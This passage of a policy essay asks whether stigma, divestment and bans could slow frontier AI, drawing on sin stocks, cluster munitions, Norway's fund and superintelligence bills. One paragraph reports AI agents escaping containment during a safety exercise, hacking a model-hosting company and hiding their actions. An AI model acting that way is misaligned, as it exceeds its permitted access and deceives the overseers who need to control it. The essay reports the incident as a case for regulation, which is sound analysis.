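The formula is hard to reconcile with the idea that shunning explains the returns on sin stocks. If sin stocks make up 2% of the market and have a correlation of 0.7 with the rest, a premium of 2.5% a year would require investors with nearly 98% of all wealth to shun them. Either most of the premium has another cause, or the formula greatly understates the effect of shunning.

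The formula may well understate the effect somewhat. It assumes that investors will swap one share for another whenever the price is slightly better, but Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo found in 2019 that large institutions are much less flexible than this, so prices would have to fall further to attract buyers. Even if the effect on the AI companies were ten times as large, though, the data centre would need to earn only about $1.05 billion.

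Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against data from 2002 to 2021. When a company joined the FTSE4Good index, its share price rose by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance. This test can't show how prices would respond if many investors refused to hold a company's shares, because little money followed the index. The largest fund tracking it held $12 billion in 2021, when the American stock market was worth about $50 trillion.

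Refusing to supply new money, unlike selling existing shares, would reduce the cash a company receives. This could matter for AI start-ups, which repeatedly raise money from investors. Berk and van Binsbergen expect a refusal to make little difference when the business is profitable, because other investors will step in. AI companies' fast-growing revenue makes replacement investors easier to find. A refusal would be more effective if only a few investors could supply the sums involved and most of them refused.

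Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares and using the votes, which requires less capital than divestment. This is difficult at the largest technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Google's parent company, hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can embarrass them at an annual meeting but not outvote them.

### The makers of cluster munitions

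The campaign against cluster munitions is often cited as a success for divestment. The Nordic Page's *American Weapons Producers Excluded from the Norway’s Government Fund* (2013) names Lockheed Martin and Alliant Techsystems as companies that Norway's state investment fund had barred since 2005. Both had been involved in making cluster munitions. In 2007 Belgium became the first country to prohibit investment in cluster munition manufacturers, and about ten others later followed.

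Norway barred another American company, Textron, in January 2009. Textron makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, and also made the CBU-105, a cluster bomb with sensors that seek out vehicles. In August 2016 it announced it would stop making the bomb, which left the United States without a manufacturer of cluster munitions.

Textron blamed falling orders and said the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up a shipment to Saudi Arabia, which had used the bombs in Yemen. Losing customers therefore seems to have mattered more than losing shareholders, especially since Textron had carried on for seven years after Norway barred it.

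The stigma still contributed, because officials would have had less reason to block the sale of an ordinary bomb. Investors' blacklists helped to maintain that stigma, and Textron, which also sold aircraft, had little to gain from being on them. But Textron gave up only a small part of its business, and the Pentagon has since ordered cluster shells from Israel. Blacklists work poorly against manufacturers that are state-owned or don't need foreign shareholders.

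### Fossil fuel divestment as a message

In about 2011, students at American universities began demanding that their colleges sell shares in coal, oil and gas companies. By 2023, more than 1,600 institutions with about $40 trillion in assets had made some commitment to divest. The $40 trillion includes everything the institutions own, not just the shares they sold, and some institutions promised only to avoid coal.

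Many organizers of fossil fuel divestment campaigns never expected to bankrupt oil companies by selling shares. In a 2013 report for Oxford University, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury agreed that the direct financial effects would probably be small. They thought stigma was the greater danger to the industry, because it could scare off customers, employees and politicians. Nearly all the earlier divestment campaigns they reviewed, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa, had been followed by restrictive laws. This suggests that such campaigns can help bring about legislation, but people remember the ones that became large, and those usually had many other ways of influencing legislators.

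*The Analogical Construction of Stigma as a Moral Dualism*, by George Ferns and colleagues (2022), examined how the activists used two kinds of analogy to build the stigma. "Deep" analogies presented the activists as heirs to an earlier moral struggle and transferred its emotions to the new one. For example, in 2014 Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who had helped lead the struggle against apartheid, called for a boycott of the fossil fuel industry like the one against apartheid South Africa.

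"Surface" analogies linked the industry to one already in disgrace, such as tobacco. They helped a wider public see what was wrong with oil companies, while the deep analogies gave the movement moral energy. Together, the two kinds of analogy divided the world into good people and a bad industry. Ferns and colleagues conclude that even fringe activists can stigmatize a powerful industry if they borrow meanings that people already accept. This resembles the grafting that Price described in the landmine campaign.

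The analogies show how activists gained attention more clearly than they show what the industry lost. Oil companies can still raise money, and the world still burns enormous amounts of oil. Coal companies have had more trouble because many large banks and insurers now refuse to support new mines or power stations. A mine needs new loans and insurance, which relatively few firms provide, so those firms have more influence than people trading existing shares. But coal was also losing customers to cheap natural gas and renewable energy, which gave banks a financial reason to stop lending.

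### Norway's fund and the largest technology companies

Norway's oil wealth fund, the world's largest fund of its kind, holds shares in more than 7,000 companies. For two decades, an independent Council on Ethics examined companies for serious wrongdoing and could recommend that the fund exclude them. The reasons for each exclusion were public. According to a report published by LO, the Norwegian confederation of trade unions, investors in other countries treated the council's recommendations as an important reference. The council was therefore well placed to stigmatize a company, whatever effect the fund's share sales had on the company's share price.

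In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar because Israeli forces had used its bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. American politicians reacted angrily, and some threatened Norway with tariffs and visa restrictions. More than half of the fund is invested in the United States. In November the Norwegian parliament stopped the council from recommending exclusions. The council could still recommend pressing a company to change or lifting an old exclusion.

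Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, had worried that the ethical rules might bar the fund from some of the world's largest companies. Xinhua, citing Reuters, also quotes him as saying that civilian and military products have become hard to tell apart. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell cloud computing and AI to armies as well as to shops and hospitals, and their shares are a large part of any broad portfolio. Norway could exclude a maker of cluster bombs with little effect on the fund's returns, but excluding these companies would have a noticeable effect.

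Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, runs the country's wealth fund. Its governor, Ida Wolden Bache, said that measures that strengthen confidence in the fund at home might weaken its position abroad, according to Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad*. In the white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), Norwegian ministers warned that foreigners might see the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy and retaliate.

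A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank, proposed new rules on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes the main changes. The council would again assess companies but would not recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide, and would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The fund could also buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons in allied countries recognized as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

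The nuclear proposal caused the most anger. Gjedrem said it was "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within that treaty, according to *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* by ICAN, the main international campaign for a nuclear ban. The current rules exclude more than a dozen Western companies, including Boeing and Airbus. Both straddle categories, but their airliners did not protect them from a rule that applied to any maker of nuclear weapons or their components. A written rule can therefore overcome the dilution that Vergne found in public opinion, as long as politicians keep the rule.

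Other proposals matter more for AI. One would have Norges Bank consider whether excluding a company would leave the fund less broad and diversified. Schjerva (2026), in the Norwegian opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, criticizes this as "too big to exclude", because the larger a company grows, the harder it becomes to use the fund's strongest sanction against it. Norges Bank would also have to consider political retaliation, which would further protect companies from powerful countries. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the committee would allow financial considerations to override ethical ones.

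Schjerva also points to a proposal under which the fund would normally not exclude a company for selling a generic product that a customer uses to commit serious abuses. There is a reasonable case for this, since nobody would blame a paper company for what governments print. But cloud computing and general-purpose AI models are arguably generic too, so under this rule a developer could sell them to an abusive army with little risk of exclusion.

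Berk and van Binsbergen might welcome part of the change, because they think shareholders achieve more by voting than by selling. But the fund owns only about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and it would have to persuade founders who can outvote everyone else. Pressing a company in private meetings also doesn't stigmatize it publicly. Exclusion probably never cost large companies much money, so its main value to campaigners was the public judgement of a respected investor.

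The proposals now go through a public consultation, and the government plans to bring its conclusions to parliament in spring 2027. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose support the governing Labour Party needs to pass its budget, oppose investment in nuclear weapons makers, as do some Labour politicians. The right-wing Progress Party supports it. The objections have mostly concerned nuclear weapons, so the provisions that would shield large technology companies may pass more easily.

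## What in frontier AI could be condemned?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose. The same model may draft letters, write software and help chemists plan experiments, so anyone who wants to stigmatize it has to say which part of it, or whose conduct, is wrong. Campaigners and politicians have proposed at least six targets: AI as a whole, the largest models, particular uses, particular behaviours such as self-improvement, superintelligence, and the companies racing to build it.

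The earlier campaigns suggest five questions to ask about each target: whether people can tell it apart from things they value, whether it has identifiable victims, who loses if it is eliminated, whether there is a substitute, and whether anyone can check that it is gone. Landmines did well on all five, although a government could hide a small stockpile. The answers for AI are rough judgements.

| Target | Separate from what people value? | Identifiable victims? | Who loses? | Substitutes? | Can anyone check? |
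|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | No | Yes, with many unrelated complaints | Most users and businesses | Older software and human labour | Partly. Large data centres are visible |
| The largest models | Partly | None from size as such | Leading developers and their customers | Smaller models | Fairly well, by counting chips |
| Particular uses | Usually | Yes, for some uses | Few people | Usually | Often, but only afterwards |
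| Self-improvement | Poorly | Hardly any so far | Leading developers | Human researchers, who are slower | Only from inside the company |
| Superintelligence | In principle | None yet | Developers, investors and people hoping for its benefits | Narrower AI, for some purposes | Only with an agreed threshold |
| The companies | Partly | Yes, for particular products | Staff, shareholders and customers | Competitors | Public conduct, but not research |

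### All AI and the largest models

Hardly anyone proposes to ban AI altogether, but some politicians want to restrict the data centres it depends on. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. People who live near data centres complain about noise, water and electricity bills, and politicians in both parties oppose them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have united against data centres.

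Data centres have real victims, and inspectors can easily find the building sites. But a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also store hospital records, and most of the neighbours' complaints are unrelated to the model's capabilities. A company can answer those complaints by paying for its own power station or building somewhere else. Local opponents did stop some nuclear reactors, but a utility needs its power station within reach of its customers, while a developer can train a model thousands of miles from its users.

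Other campaigners have targeted the largest models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) still quoted the letter in a draft of the data centre bill, long after developers had built more powerful models. Few people now fear a model as capable as GPT-4, so a stigma against everything above that level would have been hard to maintain.

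A threshold in computing power is more exact. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause work on any system whose training takes 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

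Developers can estimate the operations in advance by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than three times the threshold.

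With 10,000 of the Nvidia chips common in 2024, a developer would need about a month to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This takes a large facility, so inspectors who knew where the chips were could check compliance with a threshold at that level fairly well. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, because developers can get the same ability with fewer operations as training methods improve. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable each year. A threshold can help to enforce a stigma, but people would find it difficult to feel moral revulsion at a number of operations, so campaigners still need something else for them to condemn.

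### Particular uses

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organizations published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories, more than 200 prominent people including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A red line is a specified AI use or behaviour that campaigners want prohibited everywhere. The organizers did not commit themselves to any particular red lines, but they gave eight examples, four of them uses:

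- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving people into thinking that a chatbot is human

These uses do better on the five questions than AI as a whole, though unevenly. No company loses sales if AI is kept out of nuclear launch decisions, and officers can make those decisions instead. China and the United States already accept this principle, though neither could easily check whether the other was complying. A company that has to disclose that its telephone agent is a machine can still use it. Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance have eager buyers, and the campaigns against both have had trouble.

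AI "nudification" apps are an example of a condemned use. The European Union's ban on these apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026. EU lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act through an amending law that took effect in July. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Fake sexual images made with AI had identifiable victims. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, more than twenty girls learned that boys they knew had been sharing fake nudes of them, and a court later put fifteen minors on probation. At the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, and very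 few of its critics wanted to abolish chatbots.

The European Parliament's version of the ban, from March 2026, exempted AI systems with effective safeguards against making such images. Regulators can judge an app built to undress people by its design, as governments do with lasers built to blind, and a general image editor by whether its developer took precautions. An editor that passes this test can stay on sale, much as toxic chemicals remain lawful for other purposes under the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons.

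This use was much easier to condemn than a capability such as realistic image editing would be. People already thought it wrong to share intimate pictures without consent, and worse if the pictures showed children, so campaigners could graft the new norm onto a very strong old one. Film studios, advertisers and people retouching family photographs need realistic editing, but none of them need to digitally undress strangers. No respectable company was willing to defend the practice, so by the test Price applied to poison gas, it was stigmatized before the law changed.

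Regulators can also test for it by giving an app a photograph of a consenting adult and asking for a nude. They will find it harder to enforce the ban against app makers outside the EU or people who run a downloaded model at home. The ban is too new for anyone to know how much it will reduce the abuse, but it has shown that governments can forbid a use of general-purpose AI without fighting the whole industry.

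### The same training produces both

Banning every bad use of frontier AI would not satisfy many of its critics, because they fear a system that acts against the wishes of its users and developers. When Sanders announced his bill, he cited an incident, described by Axios, in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for answers to help them complete a task, and they tried to hide what they were doing. Under a ban on malicious hacking, the public could have condemned the hack, but no customer had chosen to use the agents for a forbidden purpose, so there was no obvious culprit except perhaps the developer.

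If a system is dangerous because of what it can do, the offence has to be building it. This is the main difficulty in applying a purpose-based ban to frontier AI, because developers do not build the dangerous abilities separately from the useful ones. They first train a model to predict vast amounts of text and computer code, then reward it for completing tasks such as repairing software. This training makes the model better at planning, writing code and correcting its own mistakes. A bank pays for those abilities because they save its programmers time. The same abilities would let the model help design its successor or break into a computer.

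The capabilities that make frontier AI valuable also make it dangerous, as if a fertilizer plant could not operate without also producing sarin. The more reliably a model can work alone for days, the more a customer will pay for it and the more damage it could do if it escaped control.

Developers can separate some dangerous capabilities from the ones customers want. They can leave detailed texts about pathogens out of the training data, or train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and most customers would never notice. This works best for specialized knowledge and can't work for general competence, which is what customers are buying.

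### Self-improvement

Some campaigners therefore condemn particular AI behaviours, whatever their purpose. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also gave examples of this kind, which would prohibit AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, AI that nobody can shut down if control over it is lost, and AI that can copy or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization".

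Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still, has attracted the most political interest. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants a temporary ban on it. Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* singles out automated AI research as a threat Congress should act on. In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X and said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it might attract Republicans.

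Part of the appeal is that hardly any customers would have to give anything up. They could keep the models they already use, though later ones would arrive more slowly. The moral claim, that AI should not be in charge of building more powerful AI, is also easy to understand and short enough for a banner. The subject is no longer speculative. The day before Casar's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports both the estimate and the post.

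But it is hard to say where self-improvement starts. A commenter on the red lines call pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware, evaluate models and provide feedback during training. Banning all of this would stop ordinary work, but a ban on only fully automated research would be easy to evade, because a company could have a person approve the AI's decisions without really examining them. The phrase "without explicit human authorization" has the same weakness, since a hurried manager could authorize work without reviewing it carefully. Opponents of autonomous weapons met the same problem when they tried to define human control.

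Another commenter objected that the examples would cover harmless systems, since some optimization programs copy and vary candidate solutions and some industrial controllers are meant never to turn off. This objection is weaker, because a careful drafter could exclude both. As others replied, copying inside a closed program is quite different from spreading across the internet, and an operator can still cut the power to a controller. Careful drafting would not, however, make it clear how much of a company's research its AI did last month. Inspectors would need access to the company's records and staff, and the public would have to trust their findings.

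### Superintelligence as an aim

In October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They acknowledge that AI tools may bring great benefits, and they condemn the goal of building superintelligence rather than existing products.

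The organizers of the red lines call decided not to centre their text on the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. When a commenter asked why their examples left out superintelligence, an organizer answered that the line on self-improvement was meant to cover its precursors. The superintelligence statement names superintelligence directly, which is clearer, and more than 100,000 people signed it.

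A broader coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March to help keep humans in charge of AI. The American Federation of Teachers endorsed it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. They could agree partly because the declaration covers so much, including superintelligence, off-switches, children and the concentration of power. This breadth helps recruit allies, but a stigma needs a narrower target. A teacher worried about pupils' essays and an engineer worried about extinction may both want humans in charge but disagree about which company has done something shameful.

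Superintelligence does not exist yet, so it has no customers or victims. But people who expect it to cure diseases would lose a hoped-for benefit if nobody built it. Campaigners would have to persuade them that narrower AI can do enough of the same work, or that superintelligence is too risky.

People also disagree about what superintelligence is.

| Who is defining it | Definition |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
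| ControlAI, a campaign group | AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or is capable of disempowering humanity |
| Their bill as introduced, 23 September 2026 | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity |

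The definition in ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* makes a good slogan, and the group says that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign. But an inspector could not use it, because it describes a system's consequences rather than the system itself. By the time anyone could show that an AI was more powerful than a nation, it would be too late to forbid it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued when they announced their bill, sets the bar too low. Some existing models arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, and nobody could say with confidence what they could "easily be modified" to do. The bill itself sets a higher bar, but Sanders and Casar would still have to decide which tasks count.

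President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" even harder to stigmatize. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" from now on, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government can take pride in something that others want to make shameful, as has happened with nuclear weapons. If Trump's usage caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on every chatbot.

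*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain have also tried to ban superintelligence. In a speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, one of them compared it to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", under nobody's command. This is another example of grafting, here onto the fear of a foreign army. The comparison is shrewd because people don't consider whether an occupying army could be useful to them.

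### The act and its precursor traits

Sanders and Casar tried to solve the problem of definition by also banning the steps that lead to superintelligence. Their act defines a "precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reports in Reason and Roll Call name five of them:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
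- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Sanders's bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Penalties would reach 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The ban on possession resembles the one in the landmine treaty. Read literally, it could apply to both a university that downloaded such a model and the company that trained it.

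Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the act would outlaw AI already in use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the act's sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the act's list. The act covers any system that can automate research, even if it is debatable whether current models "greatly" accelerate it. Reason adds that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that the act mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

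Casar had partly answered this objection in September, before Reason published it, when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his excitement about medical breakthroughs. He was right that some systems would be exempt, since a program that reads X-rays has none of the listed traits. But his answer doesn't resolve the objection for general-purpose models, which are what most people mean by AI. When Casar called for a narrower ban on self-improvement in November, an interviewer asked how it would work, and he referred back to the act, so the narrower proposal has the same problem.

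The sponsors could reply more boldly that the act is meant to cover existing models. They cited those models' abilities as a reason to legislate, and if the abilities are dangerous, the fact that companies already sell the models is no defence. This is a consistent argument for regulation, but a stigmatization campaign that relied on it would lose the advantage of condemning something nobody uses yet. Office workers who had readily denounced superintelligence would learn that the act treats the models they use to write reports as forbidden precursors to it.

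Even people who want strong regulation disagree about the act. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, which endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, praised Sanders and Casar for raising the issue but asked for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would leave the United States behind. He also calls the sponsors naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance and complains that they neglect present harms.

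### Can campaigners spare narrow AI?

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies could keep developing narrow tools and models well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They would have to show a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that people could control systems with more "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" before building them.

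This is the best reply to the difficulty that the same training produces both the products and the danger. Aguirre draws a line between models, with the riskiest combination of qualities on the far side, so he does not need to separate the products from the danger inside a single model. A protein-folding program may be extremely capable but isn't general, and an ordinary chatbot is general but can do little by itself, so neither has the full combination. Customers could keep most of what they have now, at least if regulators set the line near the present frontier.

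His proposal also gives campaigners something better to condemn than a capability. They could condemn building a very powerful system before showing that anyone can control it. People see nothing shameful in new medicines, but they would be appalled by a company that sold one without testing it. Applying this old norm to AI does not require the public to believe that superintelligence would be evil. The norm may be a weaker basis for a taboo than the landmine treaty's "never under any circumstances", because each company will say that its own tests are good enough.

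Scientists have kept to an artificial line inside a valuable field before, but the precedent is only partly encouraging because the line did not restrict their work for the first three decades. In 1984 a British committee recommended that researchers should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Britain and several other countries made this law. The exact number was chosen partly for convenience, but it was clear, and researchers respected it while they continued to work on infertility. Until 2016, though, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for anything like 14 days. By 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers had taken growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited practices, though the limit remained law in Britain.

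Drawing the line at the frontier of AI would cost developers a great deal of money from the first day, because customers pay most for the newest and most autonomous models. It would also hold back better versions of products that people already like. Someone who uses AI to write software may agree that superintelligence is a terrible idea and still want next year's model. Campaigners who exempt existing AI still can't promise to exempt every improvement to it, and they would do well to admit this.

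Inspectors may be able to identify a chemical weapon from an amount of a chemical that doesn't fit its stated purpose. But an AI developer can nearly always justify a larger model by saying that customers want a better one, and this will usually be true. Inspectors therefore can't infer a forbidden aim from the size of a training run alone, and would have to rely on an agreed threshold or the companies' announcements. Several companies have openly said they want to build superintelligence, which makes the aim easy to condemn for now. If saying so became embarrassing, they could stop using the word and continue the work.

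### The companies racing to build it

It may be simpler to condemn the companies. Miller's essay on a moral backlash blames the people who build AGI. Similarly, Sanders and Casar promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A handful of companies lead the field, their chief executives are famous, and some of them have publicly warned about the dangers of their own work. Devers and colleagues expect an accusation to succeed more easily when the accused could have avoided the offence. A company that hurries to build a product it calls dangerous is an easy target for such an accusation.

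Sanders has made the charge in almost those terms. He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The companies can answer that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same thing. This answer has some force if the rival really is less careful, but every company in a race can give it. Campaigners could also condemn the racing itself, meaning any company's attempt to get ahead before solving the problems it has acknowledged. That would let them distinguish careful developers from careless ones, which categorical stigma would not do.

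Anger at oligarchs may also distract campaigners from the danger of the technology. Superintelligence would be no safer if a charity or a government built it. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a national wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept shares in those companies, the public would profit when they did well, and voters might become less willing to restrict them. People who resent the companies' wealth and people who fear their products can campaign together for a while, but a fairer division of the profits would satisfy only the first group.

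Customers and investors who leave one developer can move to another, perhaps a Chinese one, so it is easier to blame the companies than to do without them. Workers may be harder to replace. Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar act. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

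## Could condemnation change what AI companies do?

AI companies have already lost some customers, building sites and contract terms because of condemnation. There is no good evidence that it has reduced how much people use AI or how fast companies develop it. Whether it could do so depends mainly on how easily the companies can replace what their critics withhold, such as labour, money, chips or permission to build.

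### Miller's argument

The fullest case for the power of condemnation is Geoffrey Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote the essay in 2023 for a contest about whether someone would build AGI by 2043. He complained that most forecasters focused on the technical difficulty and assumed that talent and money would keep flowing in. He thought an angry public could cut off both.

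Miller expected everyday AI to set off the backlash by putting professionals out of work, producing disturbing pornography, or helping terrorists to kill. Unemployed lawyers and journalists would have the education and free time to organize. Campaigners could draw on a fear of AI that generations of films and novels have already created.

He thinks AI companies would lose staff if outsiders saw AI research as evil. Researchers would lose friends and marriages over it, and many would move to computer security or video games, which also pay well. Investors would add AI to the industries they avoid, and a parent company such as Google might close or sell its AI laboratory to rescue its share price. Chipmakers, cloud companies, banks and landlords would drop AI developers for fear of sharing the disgrace. Governments could pass laws that had no chance before, and citizens would report anyone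 who worked on AGI in secret.

Some of Miller's argument fits poorly with evidence from other industries. Selling a large company's shares barely raises its cost of capital. Miller expects stigma to contaminate the whole firm, but Vergne found that belonging to several categories dilutes it. Miller also writes that the horrors of the First World War made it "fairly easy" to ban chemical weapons, but governments did not agree to ban their possession until 1993. His prediction about staff is more plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can earn a living elsewhere.

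### Is AI too broad and too useful?

One reader of Miller's essay objected that AI is too broad a category to stigmatize. If a company sells a murderous drone, the reader expected people to blame that company and other AI developers to join in the condemnation. This is roughly what happened with nudification apps, which European lawmakers banned without turning against chatbots or image editors. So the abuses that Miller expects to discredit AI may hurt only the reputations of those responsible.

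Another reader thought that a stigma would have to be nearly universal, like the one on incest, to hold back something as lucrative as AI. His example was pornography, which many people disapprove of but which is still a huge industry that has no trouble hiring programmers. He expected that if AI became shameful, people would keep using it in private.

Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make. A producer needs a couple of performers, a small crew, a few thousand dollars of equipment and a rented house for a day. An AI developer needs scarce engineers, a lot of capital, cloud computing and long property leases, so many more people could refuse to deal with it. The reader answered that the big pornography websites also employ many engineers, and that a stigmatized AI industry might reorganize in the same way, with thousands of scattered developers and a few large companies doing the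 training.

The case of Pornhub, the best-known of those websites, partly supports Miller. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on the site after *The New York Times* reported that it hosted videos of rape and child abuse. Within days, Pornhub deleted millions of videos from unverified users. These two suppliers forced a change that years of disapproval had not, but the site and the industry survived.

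Miller is right that frontier AI depends on a few suppliers, but a supplier is useful to campaigners only if it can afford to refuse business. Visa and Mastercard could drop Pornhub at almost no cost to themselves. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, earns about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres, so it is one of the last companies that would want to cut the AI industry off.

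Miller also answers people who think the benefits of AGI are too great for a backlash to succeed. He argues that the public would stop believing in the good qualities of anything it had stigmatized, much as Goffman argued about stigmatized people. This could well work against AGI or superintelligence, whose benefits are still only promised, but it is much less likely to work on someone whose chatbot has already helped them, for example by finding a mistake in their tax return.

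### Could it backfire on the campaigners?

A third critic accepted that stigma can work but thought it was too early to use it. Calling someone evil forces onlookers to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad person. If most people already agree with the accuser, the accused loses. Meat-eaters feel this pressure in parts of India where most people are vegetarian, but elsewhere militant vegans have mostly harmed their own reputation. The critic thought a small movement should first use its credibility to persuade people.

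Condemnation is particularly risky for campaigners against AI, because much of the authority behind their warnings comes from AI scientists and even company executives. If campaigners persuade the public that these people are villains, the public may also stop believing what they say about the danger. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) describes a version of this problem, in which most people agree that the industry needs oversight but few trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them.

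Miller replied that most people already agree but do not know they are in the majority. In one survey, 55% of Americans said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. People hesitate to condemn a practice if they think they are alone, so on this view campaigners should publicize how many share their concern. This is a reasonable account of how some stigmas spread, but agreeing with a survey question requires no sacrifice, so it does not show that those people would refuse to use AI or think less of a neighbour who builds it.

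The critic also suggested targeting chief executives rather than ordinary researchers, since the public already has less sympathy for leaders. This would protect campaigners' relations with the staff, but it would give up the pressure on individual researchers that Miller thinks would be most effective. Another reader pointed out that Miller, who did not want AI to become a partisan issue, had attacked it in another post as a liberal project. Liberals who had no opinion about AI might then start to defend it.

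### The scale of the industry

Far more people use AI now than when Miller wrote. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users in June 2026, three and a half years after its launch. About 49% of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and roughly a quarter of adults use them every day. Americans also became more worried about AI over the same period.

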